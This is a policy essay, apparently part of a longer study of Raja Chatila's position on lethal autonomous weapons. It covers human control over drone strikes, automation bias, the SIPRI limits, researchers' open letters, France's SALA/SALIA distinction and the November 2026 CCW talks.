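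The IEEE committee asked how long an operator's permission can remain valid after the machine has requested it. Suppose a drone over a town photographs a pickup truck with a long tube in the back and classifies the tube as a rocket launcher. The picture takes 40 seconds to reach the operator, who has 15 seconds to approve the strike. The missile then flies for 30 seconds. When it lands, the picture is 85 seconds old. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second could have covered about 120 metres in that time, so a family that was well outside the frame could be standing beside the truck.

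| Condition | Still picture, 15 seconds | Live video, several minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Up-to-date information | Fails: 85 seconds old at impact | Mostly met, if the operator can divert the missile |
| Sufficient information | Fails: the picture shows only the truck | Better: the operator can look at the street |
| Awareness of how the machine selects information | Fails: no time to ask for other images | Possible, if the display allows it |
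| Clarity about who defined the target | Fails unless the operator already knows | Possible, with someone to ask |
| Explanation from the system | Fails: no time to examine it | Possible, if the explanation is accurate |
| Traceability | Met: the log records the approval | Met |
| Identified responsibility | Met on paper | Met |

Perhaps a contractor built the "launcher" model from images of another war, and it mistakes the pipes that plumbers in this town carry in their pickups for launchers. The log would still list the operator as the person who approved the strike. Traceability and identified responsibility are the easiest conditions to satisfy, and alone they mainly ensure that someone can be blamed.

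Extra time doesn't help by itself either, because the operator also needs fresh images. If he studies the same still picture for five minutes, he understands it better, but the street may have changed in that time.

### Limits set before launch

The 2020 report for SIPRI and the Red Cross relies less on the operator's last-minute judgement. Boulanin and colleagues propose combining three sets of measures:

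- *Limits on the weapon* restrict its targets, the area it covers and how long it operates, and provide a way to deactivate it.
- *Limits on the surroundings* keep the weapon away from civilians, or civilians away from the weapon, for the duration of the attack.
- *Human supervision* lets someone watch the weapon and intervene.

The legal standard behind these measures requires the user to be reasonably certain of an attack's effects and able to limit them. In the pickup case, a commander could have restricted the drone to purely military objects such as radars, or kept it out of the town. Either limit would have prevented the strike without anyone needing to spot the plumber's pipes in fifteen seconds. Boulanin and colleagues leave open whether and when it is ethically enough for a human to approve or veto a machine's proposal.

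They have good reason not to depend on supervision alone. Research on automation shows that people pay less attention to a system the more reliable they believe it to be. Some operators make the opposite mistake and ignore correct information, which the report blames for the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Others cannot catch up when an emergency suddenly requires them to act. American Patriot air defences, whose commander described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", were involved in two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003 because of this problem.

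These cases come from air defence and predate today's targeting software. Human Rights Watch describes newer decision-support systems that help armed forces choose targets but leave the attack to people. Some rely on mobile phone data, which cannot give a precise location or establish who is carrying the phone. Many cannot show the basis for a recommendation, so an operator has little to check it against. This is evidence of defects in the tools, but it does not measure how often operators accept a wrong recommendation, which is needed to judge whether human approval works as a safeguard.

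Better software may barely reduce wrongful strikes if operators come to trust it and check it less carefully. To take invented numbers, suppose that a system proposes 100 targets, of which 10 are wrong, and a wary operator catches 8 of the mistakes, so 2 wrongful strikes go ahead. An improved version gets only 2 of 100 targets wrong, but the operator now trusts it and catches one mistake in ten. On average, 1.8 wrongful strikes still go ahead, although the software makes a fifth as many errors. Limits on targets, places and times would help in both cases, because they do not depend on the operator staying alert.

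## A ban, regulation and the researchers' open letters

A commander can limit the targets, place and duration of one attack, but only governments can make such limits binding on every army. Chatila has supported new rules and one specific prohibition, but neither of his 2018 articles calls for a general ban on autonomous weapons.

### What Chatila has endorsed

In their column, Righetti and colleagues argue that it is "not possible to advocate for the status quo". They want roboticists to supply technical expertise and help design national and international regulations. They consider it more important that roboticists set their own ethical norms and standards for weapons with increasing autonomy. They also want independent experts to advise every party to the talks, not only the countries with advanced technology. For example, a diplomat from a small country who hears that a targeting system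 is 99% accurate needs someone who knows to ask what the tests covered.

The column's moral argument goes further than its policy proposals. The claim that no algorithm should decide to kill seems to lead most obviously to a law against weapons that hunt people on their own, but it could also support a rule that a person must approve each attack, or a professional code under which engineers refuse certain work. The four don't choose between these options.

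Chatila and Tessier ask for a prohibition in their guide, but only in two sentences. They warn that systems with predictable behaviour could become unpredictable when deployed as a swarm, and conclude that "this type of use should therefore be banned". This follows from the principle of foreseeability, which they cite just beforehand from the IEEE's recommendations.

They do not explain how the unpredictability arises, but it generally arises because each machine in a swarm reacts to its neighbours, which react to it in turn. Suppose a drone has four modes: searching, following, attacking and returning. An engineer can test all four on one drone in an afternoon. Fifty such drones have 4<sup>50</sup> possible combinations of modes, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, not counting differences in position or weather.

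Mistakes can also spread from one machine to another. Suppose each drone, working alone, mistakes a particular kind of tractor for a rocket launcher 5% of the time. If three drones made their identifications independently, all three would make the mistake about once in 8,000 cases. But if the second and third drones adopt the first one's report, all three make it once in 20. An operator who sees three matching reports would be far too confident in them, even though every drone has followed its program correctly.

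The scope of the proposed ban is unclear. Read literally, it covers any swarm in which unforeseeable behaviour "may occur", which could be nearly all of them. A narrower reading, which fits the reasoning better, would still let an army send fifty drones along fixed routes to fifty targets that officers had chosen, because engineers can predict what such a group will do. Someone would have to decide how much testing is enough to call a swarm predictable.

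It is also unclear why the ban covers swarms but not single weapons that learn, which can be hard to predict too. Chatila and Tessier ask only that learning systems explain their decisions to operators. The guide gives no reason for the difference, but one guess is that a single machine has a decision to explain, whereas a swarm's attack may result from hundreds of small adjustments, none of which is itself a decision to attack.

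In the guide, Chatila and Tessier ask how designers could make self-driving cars and recreational drones harder to hijack and turn into weapons. This danger would remain even if a ban led every army to give up autonomous weapons. They also write that autonomous weapons may help to win a war but, because of their psychological effect on the victims, are unlikely to win the peace. This gives governments a reason to hesitate before using the weapons, but it doesn't show that they should be outlawed.

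### The letters and the pledge

AI researchers published the best-known call for a ban in July 2015, at a major AI conference in Buenos Aires. The signatories wanted to prohibit offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They argued that if one major power pushed ahead with developing these weapons, an arms race would be "virtually inevitable", and the weapons would become as cheap and common as Kalashnikov rifles. They warned that such weapons would be ideal for assassinations and for killing members of a particular ethnic group. By 2018 more than 3,700 researchers and 20,000 other people had signed, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Noam Chomsky, according to *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"* (Ganascia, Tessier and Powers, 2018). Because the proposed ban covers only offensive weapons, it would spare missile defences, which Righetti and colleagues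 also regard as less of a problem.

More than 100 founders of robotics and AI companies sent a second letter to the United Nations in 2017. Righetti and colleagues say it urged the UN to deal with the issues that the weapons raise, while Ganascia and colleagues say it urged the UN to resume work towards a ban. The first description is more accurate, because the founders asked governments to prevent an arms race and protect civilians but did not explicitly demand a ban. That November, hundreds of AI scientists in Canada, Belgium and Australia wrote to their own governments.

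The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 letter, followed it with a pledge in July 2018. This time the signatories, who included Google DeepMind and Musk, also promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The pledge resembles the professional norms that Righetti and colleagues had called for four months earlier, although there is no sign that their column inspired it.

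Whether Chatila signed either letter or the pledge is unsettled, so none of them is evidence of his view in either direction.

His two articles treat the letters differently. Righetti and colleagues describe them neutrally, as individual initiatives that came mainly from AI researchers, and regret that roboticists have largely stayed silent about weapons that depend on their work. Chatila and Tessier are more critical, describing three years of press articles, open letters and debates as sensational and almost empty of technical evidence. They also object that the term "killer robot" appeals to emotion and hinders ethical discussion, and point out that nobody talks of "killer missiles".

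Some of the same irritation appears in both articles, since the column opens with a complaint about "apocalyptic declarations" from famous scientists. More roboticists in the debate would also help with the lack of evidence that bothers Chatila and Tessier. But their complaint is too sweeping if it includes the UN talks, where specialists, including Chatila, had been giving technical presentations since 2014.

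### A critique of the 2015 letter

Tessier wrote a longer critique of the 2015 letter with Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, who chaired the CNRS ethics committee, and the philosopher Thomas Powers. The three share the signatories' unease about the weapons but dispute the scientific case for a ban. Parts of the critique closely match the guide, probably because Tessier worked on both, but Chatila did not sign the critique, so its arguments cannot be attributed to him.

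Ganascia and colleagues begin with the letter's definition of autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". They trace it to the 2012 US policy and complain that the signatories shortened it. The Pentagon had written "once activated" and "further intervention", and had included weapons that a supervisor can override. Without those words, a reader may imagine a weapon that no human activated.

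They accept that autonomous weapons would be new in one way, since each would receive an abstract rule describing its targets in advance, whereas for centuries soldiers have aimed at particular targets. But they doubt that engineers could write such rules or train software to apply them "within years, not decades", as the letter predicted. They argue that if people cannot tell from photographs which children are soldiers and which are playing at war, no machine could learn to do so from the same photographs. They suggest that such difficulties might delay the weapons indefinitely.

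This argument is weaker than it looks. Developers could label the photographs using facts that investigators established later, and software sometimes detects cues that people miss. More importantly, the argument holds only if whoever uses the weapon cares about mistakes. The signatories were worried about users who do not, such as a militia that wants to kill every man of fighting age in a valley. Such a militia does not need software that recognises child soldiers.

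Ganascia and colleagues also call the letter "somewhat irrelevant" because military leaders were already discussing a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. But public pressure can affect what those leaders decide, especially in talks that had made little progress.

Campaigners now answer doubts about whether autonomous weapons are feasible by citing their use in combat. Activists say that drones able to strike on their own have already been used in a few conflicts, though not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). If they are right, the letter's forecast has held up better than its critics' doubts, at least for crude weapons, although the critics were thinking mainly of machines that could assess a complex situation.

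### The European expert group

On 12 September 2018 the European Parliament called for a common European position that would guarantee human control over the critical functions of weapons. The vote was 566 to 47, with 73 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Résolution sur les systèmes d'armes autonomes* (2018). Conn (2018) reports in *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots* that members also called for an international ban.

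Chatila was a member of the European Commission's high-level expert group on AI, which listed lethal autonomous weapons among its critical concerns in its ethics guidelines of April 2019. The group warned of an uncontrollable arms race and said it supported Parliament's resolution. The guidelines come closer to backing a ban than any other text associated with him.

It is still weak evidence of his own view, because the group had 52 members who, according to a note in the guidelines, supported the overall framework without necessarily agreeing with every statement.

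### Three positions and the French distinction

Righetti and colleagues report that 22 states supported a pre-emptive ban at the end of 2017. Russia, the United States and Israel considered existing law sufficient, while most states thought that some human control was necessary and that new regulations might be needed.

The deputy Vincent Ledoux described a similar division to the French National Assembly's foreign affairs committee in July 2026 (minutes in Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères*, 2026). The table compares his account with Chatila's two articles.

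| Position | Governments, according to Ledoux | Fit with Chatila's 2018 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ban | About twenty, including Austria and Mexico | Compatible with the argument from dignity, but neither article calls for it |
| Middle position: ban some weapons and regulate others | France, Germany, Japan, United Kingdom | Closest: one prohibition, plus norms and human control |
| Existing law is enough | United States | Conflicts with the column's rejection of the status quo |

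Ledoux put Russia and China outside these groups, saying they alternated between obstruction and abstention. The countries in his middle group do not always act together. In October 2026 France and Germany joined a coalition of 50 states that asked for a strict negotiating mandate, but Britain did not back the coalition's statement, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a report in *The Guardian*.

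France's version of the middle position depends on a distinction that the defence ministry's ethics committee drew in April 2021. France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons (SALA, from the French initials) but may accept lethal weapons with some autonomy (SALIA). According to Pribetich, a weapon is rejected if it can change the terms of its own mission or attack without human validation. It is acceptable if it operates within a strictly defined framework, in situations its users have planned for, and a person makes the final decision to attack.

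Some French deputies doubt that the line will hold. In the foreign affairs committee, Aurélien Saintoul objected to the ethics committee's second opinion, issued in early 2025, because he thought it let armed forces adjust the degree of automation to the circumstances. A drone might need an officer's approval on peacetime patrols but not once the enemy started jamming its radio link. Pribetich replied that the second opinion continued the first, but his own resolution asks the government to clarify its position publicly.

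The ban on swarms that Chatila and Tessier propose depends on whether anyone can foresee what the machines will do together, whereas France's position depends on who decides to attack. A swarm in which an officer approved every shot could be acceptable to France but still fall under their ban if its movements were unpredictable. France would reject a single drone that chose its own human targets, but a ban on swarms would not cover it. Chatila and Tessier would presumably object to such a drone too, given what they write about human control, but they don't propose a specific ban on it.

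### From the draft text to the November 2026 conference

In resolution 80/57 of December 2025, the UN General Assembly welcomed the progress of the CCW's experts and called their draft, the rolling text, an important step. Such resolutions carry political weight but do not oblige any state to negotiate.

Pribetich and other Socialist deputies then tried to push the French government further by tabling a resolution in May 2026 in favour of a binding treaty. The European affairs committee adopted an amended version on 17 June. The foreign affairs committee approved it unanimously on 15 July, after updating its reference to the rolling text from the May 2025 version to that of 5 June 2026. The resolution would become final without a floor vote unless someone requested a debate within fifteen days of its publication. It calls on CCW members to open negotiations in November but cannot bind the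 French government.

The deputies disagreed about what to do if the major powers refused. The resolution proposes a conference of like-minded states. Some members of the European affairs committee tried to delete this proposal, arguing that a treaty without the main developers of autonomous weapons would achieve little and divert effort from the CCW. At the July meeting, Laurent Mazaury, who supported the resolution, answered such doubts by citing the treaties on anti-personnel mines and chemical weapons, which he said had changed the rules.

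The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. The 50-state coalition led by Ireland had proposed 25 days of negotiations during 2027, after which the experts would submit a draft protocol. By midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the CCW works by consensus, so the majority still needed Russia and the United States to agree.

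*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his judgement of the result is partisan, but he traces how the wording changed. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

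The states agreed to draw up an instrument by 2028, again by consensus, without settling whether it would be legally binding. According to ABC News, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but conceded that it could also be viewed pessimistically. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, had wanted negotiations on an agreement to start by the end of 2026. The new mandate lets states agree on prohibitions but doesn't commit them to any, not even a narrow one such as a ban on unpredictable swarms.

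Løvold concludes that governments serious about rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. One precedent is the Ottawa Treaty of 1997, which a group of willing states negotiated after the CCW had failed to ban anti-personnel mines. The United States and Russia never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way could soon bind its members and might put pressure on other countries, but the armies most likely to build the weapons could lawfully ignore it.
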